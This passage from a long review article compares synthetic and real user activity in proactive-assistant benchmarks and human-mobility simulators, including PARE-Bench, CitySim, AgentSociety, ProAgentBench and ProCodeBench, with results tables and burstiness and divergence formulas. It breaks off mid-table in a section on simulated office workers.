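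*The over-budget flats.* In one PARE task, the user has saved several flats in the flat-hunting app, and an email arrives about the budget for the search. The task proceeds as follows:

1. The user receives a notification with part of the email, and the assistant receives all of it.
2. The assistant looks up the saved flats and compares their rents with the new limit.
3. It sends the user a list of the flats that cost too much and offers to remove them.
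4. The user can open the email to check the budget before answering.
5. If the user accepts, the assistant removes those flats from the saved list.
6. The software checks that only flats within the budget remain.

A user who did this alone would need seven actions for the first flat: open the email app, open the email, return to the home screen, open the flat-hunting app, open the saved list, select the flat and remove it. If the simulated user had the assistant's privileges, two calls to the software would be enough, and the stream would contain none of the navigation from which an assistant might guess the user's goal.

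The state machine rules out some types of error. A simulated user cannot reply to an email without opening it, edit a contact from the contact list or check out before visiting the shopping cart. If the user deletes a note, the note is gone for the rest of the run. In the ProactiveBench gym, Lu and colleagues describe a step in which GPT-4o updates each entity after every event. GPT-4o is predicting the new state, however, and nothing prevents its prediction from contradicting an earlier event. Nathani and colleagues argue that the gym cannot track state because its events are text that no software executes, but this is too strong given the update step.

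But the rules do not make the user's behaviour realistic. Every action in the stream is a valid function call, and the user sends a whole message in one step, so PARE contains no individual keystrokes either. The simulated user acts once per turn and is instructed to behave "naturally and efficiently". Real phone use is often inefficient. People open the wrong app, scroll past what they are looking for and put the phone down halfway through a message. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not reproduce fatigue, emotional states or multitasking, and that these users do not differ in personality or in how much they trust the assistant.

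### How PARE creates its tasks

The benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 tasks. A coding agent built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK drafts each task in four stages, writing a description, then the initial contents of the apps, then a sequence of events and finally the conditions for success. Another model checks that the description does not duplicate an existing task.

The sequence of events includes the correct actions for both the user and the assistant. After each of the last three stages, the software runs the scenario with these actions. If something fails, the coding agent receives the error and tries again. The researchers then review the story and the success conditions themselves.

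This gives PARE an advantage over datasets in which a model writes both the situation and the answer as text. In those datasets, the answer can require the assistant to move a meeting that appears in no calendar, and a reviewer has to spot the mistake. In PARE, the same mistake would make the scripted solution fail. But the test run cannot show whether a person would want the flats removed, so reviewers still have to judge that.

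PARE can also add irrelevant notifications, such as promotional emails. Their timing follows a Poisson process, so they arrive at random and independently of one another.

### Results on the 143 tasks

Nathani and colleagues tested seven models as assistants, with GPT-5-mini as the user. They ran each task four times, for up to ten turns each time.

| Assistant | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
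|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

The strongest of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. Qwen 3 4B had almost as many of its proposals accepted as Gemini 3 Flash, but it succeeded less than half as often. It could often work out what the user wanted but then failed to do it. Gemma 3 4B had trouble earlier, because the user responded to 74.7% of its proposals by continuing to look for information instead of accepting or refusing. Nathani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the assistant made its proposals too early.

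The ten-turn limit probably lowers all of these scores. Between 62% and 80% of the proposals that led the user to look for more information never received an answer because the run ended first. The user takes one action per turn, so opening an email and then checking another app uses a large part of the run. Some of these proposals might have succeeded with a longer limit.

The choice of user simulator also affects the results. Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 of the tasks with two other models as the user, and measured the assistants' average success rates:

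| Assistant | User is GPT-5-mini | User is Claude 4.5 Sonnet | User is Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

The success rates they report rank the assistants differently depending on which model plays the user, although they conclude that the order stays the same. Gemini 3 Flash is third with GPT-5-mini as the user but first with Qwen 3 4B as the user, eight points ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The standard errors are between one and three points, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With all three users, Qwen 3 4B is the least successful assistant and Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest share of its proposals accepted.

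The user simulator affects the scores both by judging the assistant's proposals and by producing the actions the assistant observes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a much stricter judge than GPT-5-mini, accepting 49.5% of the proposals from an assistant that also used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5-mini. When Qwen 3 4B simulated the user, all four assistants looked up more information before acting. A fairer comparison would use several user simulators and report the scores for each.

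### ProPerSim: a day in a simulated home

An activity stream can also be much coarser than a list of taps. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulates people at home over two weeks. The house comes from Smallville, a virtual town that researchers created in 2023 for 25 characters controlled by language models. GPT-4o plans each day for the resident and adapts the plan as the day goes on. In a typical entry, the resident washes and brushes their teeth from 08:00 to 08:15.

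Actions last 10 to 30 minutes because human evaluators in a pilot study often found five-minute actions artificial. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant decides whether to speak, so it makes 4 to 12 decisions during each action. Its input shows that the user is cooking, for instance, but not whether the onions are burning.

The 32 residents have different combinations of five personality traits. Gemini 2.0 Flash judges each of the assistant's decisions from the resident's point of view, giving up to one point each for content, frequency, timing and manner. Kim and colleagues trained their assistant on these ratings at the end of each simulated day, and its average score rose from about 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. At first the assistant made about 24 recommendations an hour, one at every opportunity. Training reduced this to about six an hour, which is still a lot.

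Ten graduate students rated a full day for each resident and gave an average of 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness. They judged 5.11% of the actions to be errors. Kim and colleagues do not mention any recorded days for comparison, so the ratings show only that the invented routines seemed plausible to the students.

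## Do invented location histories match the way people move?

A location history records where a phone has been and when. In the clinic example, it shows that the user stopped at a school before the appointment. An author can invent one such morning fairly easily, but weeks of movement are harder because real journeys follow statistical patterns that don't show up in a single day.

The most detailed tests of whether language models reproduce these patterns come from city simulators, which researchers build to study traffic, crowds and the use of public places. A simulator puts every invented person on a map, so researchers can compare their movements with GPS or phone records. The findings may not apply to assistant benchmarks, because these use different prompts and some give only a rough location. The sample log entries in KnowU-Bench, for instance, place the user at home, on the subway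 or at the university.

### From a plan to a place

A simulator usually creates a journey in three steps. A language model plans a person's day, then chooses a type of place, such as a restaurant, for an item in the plan. Finally, the model or a mathematical rule picks a specific restaurant.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, built a large simulator of agents controlled by language models. Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, explain how it picks destinations. Each agent has needs, such as hunger and energy, that change during the day and influence its plans. When a plan requires a journey, the model chooses a category of place, a subtype and how far to look. AgentSociety then draws a destination at random, giving each candidate i the weight w_i = ρ_k / d_i², where d_i is the distance to the place and ρ_k is the density of places in the ring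 around the agent that contains it. If the density is the same everywhere, a café 1 km away is nine times as likely to be chosen as a café 3 km away.

*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) extended this design with a memory of places. The model first fills an empty timetable with sleep and work, then adds meals, washing and errands. When the agent reaches a remaining gap, the model generates three possible activities and picks the one it predicts will satisfy the agent most.

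After each visit, the model rates the place from 0 to 1 for price, atmosphere, satisfaction and convenience. A rating starts at a neutral 0.5 or, if the agent already knows similar places, at their average. The first visit moves it 56% of the way towards the new score, so a score of 0.9 would raise a neutral rating to 0.72. Each day the rating also drifts 3% of the way back to 0.5. The model chooses an area of the city, and a formula then chooses among up to 200 places in it, with these weights:

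weight = (b + ε) / D^(1 + γ(b − 0.5))

D is the distance, b is the average of the four ratings, γ is 2, and ε is a tiny number that prevents errors. Santos and colleagues say the formula lets agents travel further for places they like. As printed, however, it does the opposite once D exceeds about 2. At a distance of 4, a favourite rated 0.9 gets a weight of 0.074, while a place with a neutral rating gets 0.125. Bougie and Watanabe don't give the unit of distance, but if it is kilometres, their agents would tend to pass over distant favourites. *CityReal*, a later simulator by Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026), uses a formula in which the effect of distance no longer depends on the ratings.

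### Patterns in real movement

*LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026) describes human mobility research as the study of how people move among meaningful places and how their journeys form patterns across a population. Four of these patterns are useful for judging the simulators.

*Trip length.* People make many short trips and few long ones. Santos and colleagues use a standard formula from research on mobile phone records, in which the frequency of trips of length r km is proportional to (r + 1.5)^−1.75 × e^(−r/400). Under this formula, trips of about 1 km are roughly 15 times as common as those of about 10 km.

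The *radius of gyration* measures how widely a person ranges. To calculate it, a researcher averages the person's recorded positions, squares each position's distance from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of those squares. Someone with half their records at home and half at an office 10 km away has a radius of 5 km. If only one record in ten is at the office, the radius is 3 km.

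Researchers can draw a day as a diagram, with a dot for each place and an arrow for each journey. The shape of the diagram is called a daily motif. Going to work and back gives two dots, while a day that includes home, a school, a clinic and an office gives four. A small set of motifs covers up to 90% of weekday patterns.

Some people often try new places, and others mostly return to places they know. Santos and colleagues call the first group "Scouters", the second "Routiners" and those in between "Regulars".

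### How to measure a mismatch

Santos and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to compare numerical quantities such as trip lengths. It is the smallest average change needed to turn one set of values into the other. Suppose three real trips are 1, 2 and 9 km long, and three simulated trips are 2, 5 and 14 km long. Pairing them from shortest to longest gives differences of 1, 3 and 5 km, so the Wasserstein distance is the average, 3 km. It has the same unit as the data, but it doesn't show whether the simulated trips were too long or too short.

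The Jensen-Shannon divergence suits categories, such as motifs or types of activity. It measures how far each of two distributions, P and Q, is from their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all categories, where p and m are a category's shares in P and M. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no categories in common. If people visit two places on 50% of real days and 80% of simulated days, and all other days count as one category, the divergence is about 0.07.

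Two groups of real people also differ by chance, and a reference sample (a second group of real people) shows by how much. If a simulator's error is no larger than that difference, the data give no reason to call the simulator unrealistic.

### The test in Paris and Shanghai

Santos and colleagues tested AgentSociety and CitySim against real movements in two regions. The Greater Paris data came from volunteers who carried GPS recorders for seven days and kept travel diaries. The Shanghai data came from a phone company and gave each user's approximate location every hour for ten days.

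The researchers selected 504 people in Paris and 500 in Shanghai, all with a stable home and workplace. They created the same number of agents, using real home and work locations as starting points. They ran both simulators three times in each region with AgentSociety's default model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Another 500 people in Shanghai served as the reference sample, but Paris had too few eligible people for a second group.

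The table gives the average difference from the real sample. The first four rows are Wasserstein distances, and the last is a Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Measure | AgentSociety, Paris | CitySim, Paris | AgentSociety, Shanghai | CitySim, Shanghai | Two real samples, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 14.83 | 7.53 | 8.73 | 3.97 | 0.48 |
| Radius of gyration (km) | 7.29 | 3.47 | 4.30 | 4.86 | 1.01 |
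| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.41 | 24.32 | 9.30 | 19.30 | 0.29 |
| Time at each place (hours) | 3.96 | 30.24 | 4.79 | 36.39 | 0.26 |
| Daily motifs | 0.1186 | 0.3272 | 0.0612 | 0.3298 | 0.0045 |

In Shanghai, AgentSociety's trip-length error was about 18 times the difference between two real samples, and CitySim's was about 8 times. These errors are too large to be explained by chance differences between groups of 500 people. Yet both simulators produced mostly short trips with a few long ones, and their agents stayed within limited areas, so a researcher who checked only the general shape of the curves would have found them realistic.

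CitySim's smaller trip-length errors do not show that a memory of places helps. Santos and colleagues found a flaw in AgentSociety that sometimes let agents choose from every place on the map, so a hungry agent could travel a long way to somewhere with no food. They corrected this flaw in CitySim but apparently not in AgentSociety. They also rebuilt CitySim from its published description because it is not public, so the original might behave differently.

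The rebuilt CitySim kept its agents at home too much. Santos and colleagues say this happened because the prompts encouraged agents to pursue hobbies, and the agents took a long time to decide as they looked for very specific destinations, such as a bird-spotting site instead of a park. The Paris error of 30.24 hours varied by almost as much (±29.63) across the three runs, so at least one run was probably far worse than the others.

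AgentSociety's agents in Paris generally went to the right areas, but activity in an area often peaked 3 to 12 hours away from the real peak. Some of this difference may be chance, because 504 people make few visits to any one small area. There was no second Paris sample for comparison.

A reference sample can also keep researchers from blaming a simulator too much. Santos and colleagues measured how much real and simulated journeys between pairs of areas overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Shanghai, with medium-sized map cells, AgentSociety scored 0.046 and CitySim 0.042, but the two real samples scored only 0.092 against each other. With so few people, most specific journeys in one sample don't occur in the other. The corresponding Paris scores of 0.088 and 0.138 are therefore hard to interpret.

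The Paris map also limited the agents' choice of meaningful destinations, because more than 57% of its 223,149 places were benches, bicycle parking, waste bins, recycling points or post boxes. Santos and colleagues suggest that missing or misclassified places may partly explain why purchases were the most underrepresented activity in AgentSociety.

### Are synthetic lives too regular?

The motifs support the common expectation that a language model will write lives that are too orderly. The simulators produced too many days with only two places, typically home and work. Real people in Paris often began and ended a day in different places, and real days in Shanghai often involved more than six places.

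How realistic a simulator looks also depends on what it is compared with. AgentSociety's motifs in Paris had a divergence of 0.119 from the real sample, but only 0.046 from a distribution published in earlier research. The real sample's divergence from that published distribution was about 0.05, so the simulator would have looked about as realistic as the real sample if both had been judged only against the published distribution.

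Predictability gives a less consistent answer. It is the highest share of a person's next locations that any method could guess correctly from the order of their past ones. Researchers calculate it by solving this equation for Π:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

S is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the sequence, and N is the number of different places. Predictability ranges from 1/N for someone who chooses among the places completely at random to 1 for someone who always follows the same order, which has an entropy of 0.

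| Region | Real people | AgentSociety | CitySim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Paris | 0.472 | 0.539 ± 0.007 | 0.598 ± 0.114 |
| Shanghai | 0.666 | 0.501 ± 0.014 | 0.689 ± 0.005 |

In Paris, both simulators were more predictable than real people, although CitySim's result varied widely between runs. Real people's predictability would probably be even lower in the general population, because the researchers chose people with a stable home and workplace. Scouters made up 15% of their sample but 27% of the full dataset.

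In Shanghai, CitySim's agents were only slightly more predictable than real people, while AgentSociety's were much less predictable. Santos and colleagues found that some AgentSociety agents moved erratically, apparently because they kept searching for places that were unavailable or too specific. Others stayed at home for almost the whole simulation. A population average may therefore hide agents that are too predictable as well as agents that are too random.

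An agent can visit only two places a day and still have low predictability. If it goes from home to a different place every day, it repeats the same simple motif, but its next destination is hard to guess. This may partly explain AgentSociety's results in Shanghai, though Santos and colleagues did not test it.

The claim that synthetic lives are too regular is therefore only partly right. In both regions, the simulators produced days that were too simple in shape, but they did not always make people's next location too predictable. Burstiness, the tendency of events to come in clusters separated by long gaps, raises a similar question and needs a separate measurement.

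### Why a believable day is weak evidence

Before Santos and colleagues tested their reconstruction, Bougie and Watanabe had GPT-4o compare anonymous daily routines from CitySim and other simulators. It rated CitySim's the most human-like on average. They also reported that the hours CitySim's agents spent on work, housework and other activities closely matched those in a Japanese national survey. However, the agents favoured famous places and sometimes left small streets too empty.

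These results are consistent with the later findings, because a day can have the right number of hours for work and sleep and still include a lunch 20 km from the office. A judge that reads a list of activities would have trouble noticing the distance without a map.

Bougie and colleagues provide a more direct test in CityReal. They argue that language models tend to reproduce their own assumptions about human behaviour instead of the habits of a particular population. To correct for this, CityReal adjusts short written instructions until the simulated population matches real statistics. Without this adjustment, the divergence from the survey's time use rose about 40-fold, from 0.0016 to 0.066, but GPT-5's rating of how human the daily activities looked fell only from 4.56 to 4.43 out of 5.

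Removing a different part of CityReal, the one that keeps an agent working towards one purpose across several activities, lowered the rating more, to 4.08, but raised the divergence less, to 0.0058. GPT-5's ratings depended more on whether a day made sense as a story than on whether the population spent its time as real people do.

CityReal matches the survey closely partly because it adjusts its agents to population statistics of the same kind. This match does not show that the agents would pass the tests in Paris and Shanghai.

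### Breaking the routine with events

Adding disruptions is another way to make synthetic movement less repetitive. *ELLMob* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models change the journeys they generate for people during major events. It used location-tagged posts from 1,100 Twitter and Foursquare users in Tokyo. The data cover Typhoon Hagibis in 2019, the first week of the COVID-19 state of emergency in 2020, the first week of the Olympics in 2021 and an ordinary month.

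In location histories for the COVID-19 emergency, most of the existing language-model methods sent people to restaurants and entertainment venues almost as they would in normal times. One went too far the other way and removed social activities altogether.

ELLMob uses GPT-4o-mini to reconcile habits with events:

1. The model summarises a person's habits from two months of their real location posts.
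2. It summarises the event's effects, such as closed railway lines or official advice to stay at home.
3. It drafts a day of movements.
4. It checks the draft against the habits and the event separately.
5. If either check fails, it revises the draft, up to three times.

One user had a habit of trying new restaurants. ELLMob's first draft for the emergency kept this person at home all day, and the habit check rejected it. The revised draft included some restaurant visits, but fewer than usual, which matched what the person did.

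Wang and colleagues also removed the checks to see how much they contributed. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated times from one activity to the next, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Version | Typhoon | COVID-19 emergency | Olympics | Ordinary month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 0.0642 | 0.1003 | 0.0617 | 0.0496 |
| No habit check | 0.0835 | 0.1235 | 0.1355 | 0.0545 |
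| No event check | 0.0680 | 0.2237 | 0.1392 | 0.0556 |
| Neither check | 0.1304 | 0.2331 | 0.1465 | 0.0639 |

The event check made the biggest difference during the COVID-19 emergency, when people had to change many habits at once. The checks made little difference in the ordinary month, when the "event" was only whether the day was a weekday or a weekend. Even with both checks, all three events were harder to reproduce than the ordinary month.

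Some of ELLMob's gains over other methods were small. During the emergency, its divergence was 0.1003, compared with 0.1013 for LLMOB, an earlier method based on a language model. During the typhoon, ELLMob identified only 59.3% of the people who went out. The paper's main comparisons do not include a second real sample, so readers cannot tell how close to zero a good divergence should be. People also choose when to post their location, so the data omits many ordinary stops.

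### What this suggests about assistant benchmarks

Assistant benchmarks may have larger errors in distance and travel time than the city simulators. The agents in Paris and Shanghai had a map, a rule about distance, and home and work locations from real people. A language model that writes a location history directly from a persona may have none of these. Such errors matter for an assistant that tells the user when to leave for an appointment, but much less for one that remembers a food allergy.

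Days with only two places could affect a wider range of tests. If an invented user normally moves only between home and work, a visit to a clinic or an airport stands out and is probably there for a reason. Real users stop at many unfamiliar places without needing help, so an assistant that learned to speak up at every new location would annoy them.

ELLMob's method would be hard to apply to an invented person because it starts from months of real behaviour. It also covers public events that affect a whole city. The disruptions that matter to a personal assistant are often private and small, such as a sick child or a missed train, and a description of the typhoon or the Olympics does little to help a model invent them.

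## How do the timing and order of synthetic activity differ from real activity?

People use their devices in bursts. Someone may send six messages in two minutes and then not use the phone for an hour. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) cites this pattern in logs of emails, mobile calls and text messages, along with several proposed causes. One is that people handle urgent tasks at once and postpone the rest, so most waits are short and a few are very long. Another is that people alternate between active and inactive periods.

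An assistant that decides when to speak has to interpret pauses. If every action in a synthetic trace follows the last one after about a second, a two-minute gap clearly signals that something has happened, but on a real computer the user may have gone to make tea.

### The burstiness score

The burstiness score, B, is a single number calculated from the gaps between events:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

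Here μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 when all the gaps are equal and about 0 when events happen at random. It approaches 1 when tight clusters alternate with very long gaps.

Suppose a user performs seven actions over 180 minutes, which leaves six gaps. If each gap lasts 30 minutes, σ is 0 and B is −1. If five gaps last 1 minute and the sixth lasts 175 minutes, the average is still 30 minutes, but the sample standard deviation is about 71 minutes. B is then (71 − 30) / (71 + 30), or about 0.41.

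A score of 0.41 is nearly the maximum for six gaps. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, showed that the number of events limits how high B can go. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum for six gaps is 0.42, and no sequence with fewer than about 70 gaps can reach 0.79. The limit was clear in a year of tweets from about 5.5 million accounts, where people who rarely tweeted could not get a high score.

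Kim and Jo proposed a corrected score that removes this ceiling. For n gaps, with r = σ/μ, it is:

A = (√(n + 1) × r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) × r + √(n − 1))

This version uses the standard deviation that divides by n, which is about 65 minutes in the example. This makes A 0.96, which better describes six actions within five minutes followed by a wait of almost three hours.

B also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. Gaps of 1, 60, 1, 60, 1 and 60 minutes have the same B as gaps of 1, 1, 1, 60, 60 and 60. The first sequence consists mostly of pairs of actions, while the second starts with a burst of four. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) describes how to tell such sequences apart by grouping closely spaced events into "bursty trains" and counting the events in each.

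A third weakness is that very different patterns can have the same score. If half the gaps last 0.1 seconds and half last 30 seconds, B is about 0, the same as for random timing. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) proposes a measure that misses fewer bursty sequences than B does, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard measure.

### ProAgentBench: when people turn to an AI tool

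Tang and colleagues used B to compare people with a language model. For a month, their recording software, LifeTrace, took a screenshot every second and logged the active application and window title. It divided the record into events, mainly when the user switched applications, and the researchers discarded events shorter than three seconds. Of the 28,528 events, 7,222 involved an AI tool. People used these tools mostly to look up information (35% of cases) or ask knowledge questions (20%).

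The burstiness score for people's interactions was 0.787, so the standard deviation of the gaps between interactions was more than eight times the average gap. The gaps followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so a gap of 100 minutes was about 32 times less likely than a gap of 10 minutes. Gaps between random events follow an exponential distribution, in which very long gaps are much rarer.

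Tang and colleagues created the synthetic version by keeping the candidate times from the human records and having a language model decide at each one whether to interact. B fell to 0.166, and an exponential distribution fitted the gaps better than a power law. They conclude that the model does not naturally reproduce human bursts, even when it can choose from realistic times.

The model's timing was close to random, with a score of 0.166. A mechanical schedule would have a negative score.

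The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in B the model caused, because picking a subset of times can lower B by itself. Suppose someone opens an AI tool ten times at one-minute intervals, at the same hour every day. Over many days, B is about 0.50. If a researcher keeps each event with probability one in ten, B drops to about 0.02, although the person's behaviour has not changed and no language model was involved.

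The size of this effect depends on what the candidate times were, which the paper doesn't make clear. If they were the moments when people used an AI tool, the model could only remove events from a bursty sequence, and B would probably have fallen whichever ones it removed. If they were all the recorded events, the comparison is fairer, because people also used an AI tool at only about a quarter of them. But the model may have chosen far fewer times than people did, and a small number of events limits how high B can be.

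A random-selection control would separate these effects. The researchers could randomly select the same number of interaction times as the model chose, repeat this many times, and calculate B for each selection. If the random selections also scored about 0.17, the model's choices would be no less bursty than chance. If they scored 0.6, the model would have spread its interactions out much more than chance. Tang and colleagues don't report such a control, even in their appendix. They also don't name the model or say how many times it chose to interact.

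The experiment therefore shows that one model's choices were far less bursty than people's, but not how much of the difference the model caused. Its task also differs from that of most synthetic datasets, where a model writes both the events and their timestamps.

For each interaction with an AI tool in the same recordings, Tang and colleagues searched the preceding ten minutes for the screenshots closest in meaning to the conversation. Most of these clues appeared shortly before the interaction, but some appeared several minutes earlier. In ProactiveMobile, by contrast, a trigger that is a user action always comes last in the trace, so an assistant tested only on these traces would not need to remember what the user did five minutes earlier.

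### ProCodeBench: developers at work

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, made a larger and better controlled comparison. They recruited 1,246 experienced developers, who worked for three days on their own industrial projects with an extension installed in the code editor VS Code. The extension recorded eight types of action:

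- editing code
- copying and pasting
- switching the view to another file or another part of one
- moving the cursor or selecting text
- running a command in the terminal
- debugging
- accepting an automatic code completion
- sending a request to a coding agent

This produced about 4.63 million events, or roughly 1,240 per developer per day. The researchers then generated one simulated trace for each real one, using the method Lu and colleagues developed for ProactiveBench. The simulator received each developer's job background, experience and main programming tools. Each simulated trace had the same length as its real counterpart and used the same eight types of action, so differences between them cannot come from one having more events.

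| Feature | Real traces | Simulated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between actions | Two peaks, near 0.1 seconds and at tens of seconds | One peak, near 1 second |
| Most common actions | Cursor selection (about 40%) and view switching (about 13%) | Editing and navigation |
| Transitions between types of action | Spread over many pairs | Mostly one edit after another, or an edit followed by navigation |
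| Detours and undone edits | Frequent | Rare |

The two peaks in the real traces correspond to quick runs of actions and longer pauses, and the simulated traces have neither. A one-second gap is too long for a click that selects a word and too short for reading a function or working out why a test failed. Li, Jia and colleagues do not calculate B, so their result cannot be compared directly with the one from ProAgentBench.

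They take the large share of cursor selections as evidence that developers spend a lot of time reading code before they change it. This is probably true, but the recording software may also inflate the figure. The cursor moves whenever someone types, pastes or jumps to another line, so one action can produce two or three records within a fraction of a second. These extra records may also account for some of the peak near 0.1 seconds. A language model that can simulate programming would be unlikely to generate them without information about how this extension records events.

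An assistant on a real computer will receive the extra records whether they reflect human behaviour or the software, so a synthetic trace that leaves them out is unrealistic in either case. But the distinction is important for claims about how people work.

#### A bug fix and a new feature

Li, Jia and colleagues illustrate the difference in exploration with two short traces, one of a real developer fixing a crash in a login function and one of a simulated developer adding automatic retries to a function that requests data.

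| Step | Real developer | Simulated developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the login file | Opens the request file |
| 2 | Goes to the login function | Goes to the request function |
| 3 | Sets a breakpoint | Adds the retry code |
| 4 | Starts the program | Adds a maximum number of retries |
| 5 | Opens a settings file | Opens the test file |
| 6 | Opens the README file | Adds a test |
| 7 | Returns to the login file | Runs the tests |
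| 8 | Looks up a function in another file | |
| 9 | Returns to the login file | |
| 10 | Adds a check for missing data | |
| 11 | Undoes the edit | |
| 12 | Adds a different check | |
| 13 | Runs the tests | |
| 14 | Selects the message about a failed test | |
| 15 | Corrects the check | |
| 16 | Runs the tests again | |

The simulated developer makes no mistakes and never looks anything up, while the real one opens two files that turn out to be irrelevant, undoes an edit and fails a test. The researchers mark six of the 16 steps as redundant.

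The example exaggerates the contrast because the two developers have different tasks. One has to search for the cause of a crash, while the other is adding retries and already knows what to write. A real developer might also have added the retries in seven steps. The pairs match the developer's background and the length of the trace, but apparently not the task. The paper says that simulated traces rarely contain detours or corrections, but it gives no rates for real or simulated traces, so readers cannot tell how typical the example is.

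These steps also look redundant only in hindsight. When the developer opened the settings file, the cause of the crash could have been there. An assistant that recognised that the developer was looking for the cause could have pointed to the right function at step 5. The undone edit at step 11 is a good sign that the developer was unsure.

Some of this disorder also disappears when researchers turn real traces into test items. Li, Jia and colleagues used a language model to look for developers' intentions in windows of 50 actions. They kept mainly intentions that involved substantial edits or an explicit request to an AI tool, and two experts reviewed the results. The final benchmark has 5,492 items. An hour spent reading code without changing it would contribute few items or none, but the benchmark keeps the steps leading up to each intention as the developer performed them.

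The recordings contain commercial code, so the researchers cannot publish the raw data. Others can submit a model for testing but cannot repeat the analysis of gaps and detours. In both this study and ProAgentBench, models fine-tuned on real records predicted real users' needs better than models fine-tuned only on synthetic ones, which suggests the two kinds of data differ in ways that affect an assistant's predictions.

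### GPT-4o's version of a day on the phone

ProAgentBench and ProCodeBench both suggest that synthetic activity is too smooth. Krüger, Sachdeva and Sobolev (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage*, found errors in several directions. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write a log of one person's phone use for a day, with an app, a start time and a duration in seconds on each line.

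The researchers tried four prompts. They wrote two short ones themselves and had GPT-4o write two detailed ones. One prompt of each kind came with a real day's log from a Samsung phone. The researchers ran each prompt twice and compared the eight resulting datasets with up to three days of real use from the same phone.

| Prompt | Real log supplied? | Run | Number of apps | Total use (hours) | Longest gap (h:mm:ss) |
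|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 1 | 15 | 6.7 | 7:33:17 |
| Short | No | 2 | 13 | 2.0 | 8:30:00 |
| Short | Yes | 1 | 10 | 42.3 | 5:41:00 |
| Short | Yes | 2 | 18 | 1.6 | Unknown, no times given |
| Detailed | No | 1 | 10 | 6.3 | 7:52:00 |
| Detailed | No | 2 | 9 | 5.8 | 7:40:00 |
| Detailed | Yes | 1 | 18 | 15.9 | No long gap |
| Detailed | Yes | 2 | 16 | 8.9 | No long gap |

The real log contained 33 apps, about twice as many as the most varied synthetic datasets. People open many apps, such as a calculator, a parking app or the settings screen, once and briefly, and GPT-4o seems to have left out much of this use.

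The total of 42.3 hours is impossible for one day. The same dataset also has a gap of almost six hours, so the invented person would have to use more than two apps at once, on average, for the rest of the day. GPT-4o apparently gave each session a plausible start time and duration without ensuring that it ended before the next began. A simple program would catch this error, but a person who read twenty lines of the log might miss it.

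Both datasets from the detailed prompt with a real log lack a period of sleep, even though the same prompt gave the most realistic session lengths, with many sessions under 100 seconds. The wording of the prompts may explain the missing sleep. The detailed prompt without a log describes the user as active mainly between 8:00 and 01:00, which practically dictates a seven-hour gap. The version with a log omits these hours and includes an instruction to generate timestamps across "a full 24-hour period". GPT-4o seems to have followed that instruction instead of inferring from the log when the owner slept.

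The shorter gaps were also wrong, but more consistently. On the real phone, most gaps between one app and the next lasted from 1 to 100 seconds, and no single length dominated. In most of the synthetic datasets, the gaps clustered around one value, either about 100 or about 1,000 seconds. Gaps in the simulated coding traces also had a single peak, but it was near one second.

A mismatch at one level of detail can disappear at another. When Krüger and colleagues treated all app use separated by less than a minute as one session, the gaps in the first dataset from the short prompt with a real log became similar to the real ones. That dataset also contains the 42.3 hours of use, so a log can have realistic gaps and still not make sense in other ways.

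Four of the five longest gaps of known length in the table last an exact number of minutes, a pattern the paper does not discuss. Real gaps measured in seconds would almost never do this. GPT-4o probably wrote many of its start times and durations in whole minutes, even though the prompts asked for seconds.

All of these results come from one phone and one model, which newer models have since replaced, and two runs per prompt are too few to show how often each error occurs. The results do show that a model can get sleep right in one dataset but not in another, depending on the prompt.

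### Too few switches or too many

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in opposite directions within a single experiment on office workers. The researchers filmed a shared office with 11 cameras for a working week and labelled what people were doing as using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or being out of the room. Five people appeared often enough for a detailed comparison, on about four days each.

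The researchers simulated these five people with three language models and six methods. Four methods relied on the model's judgement and gave it different amounts of information about the person. The other two also used statistics from the recordings, such as how often the person went from the computer to a conversation and how long each activity usually lasted.

| Information given to the simulator | Switches per day compared with real days | Variation between one person's days |
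|---|---|---|
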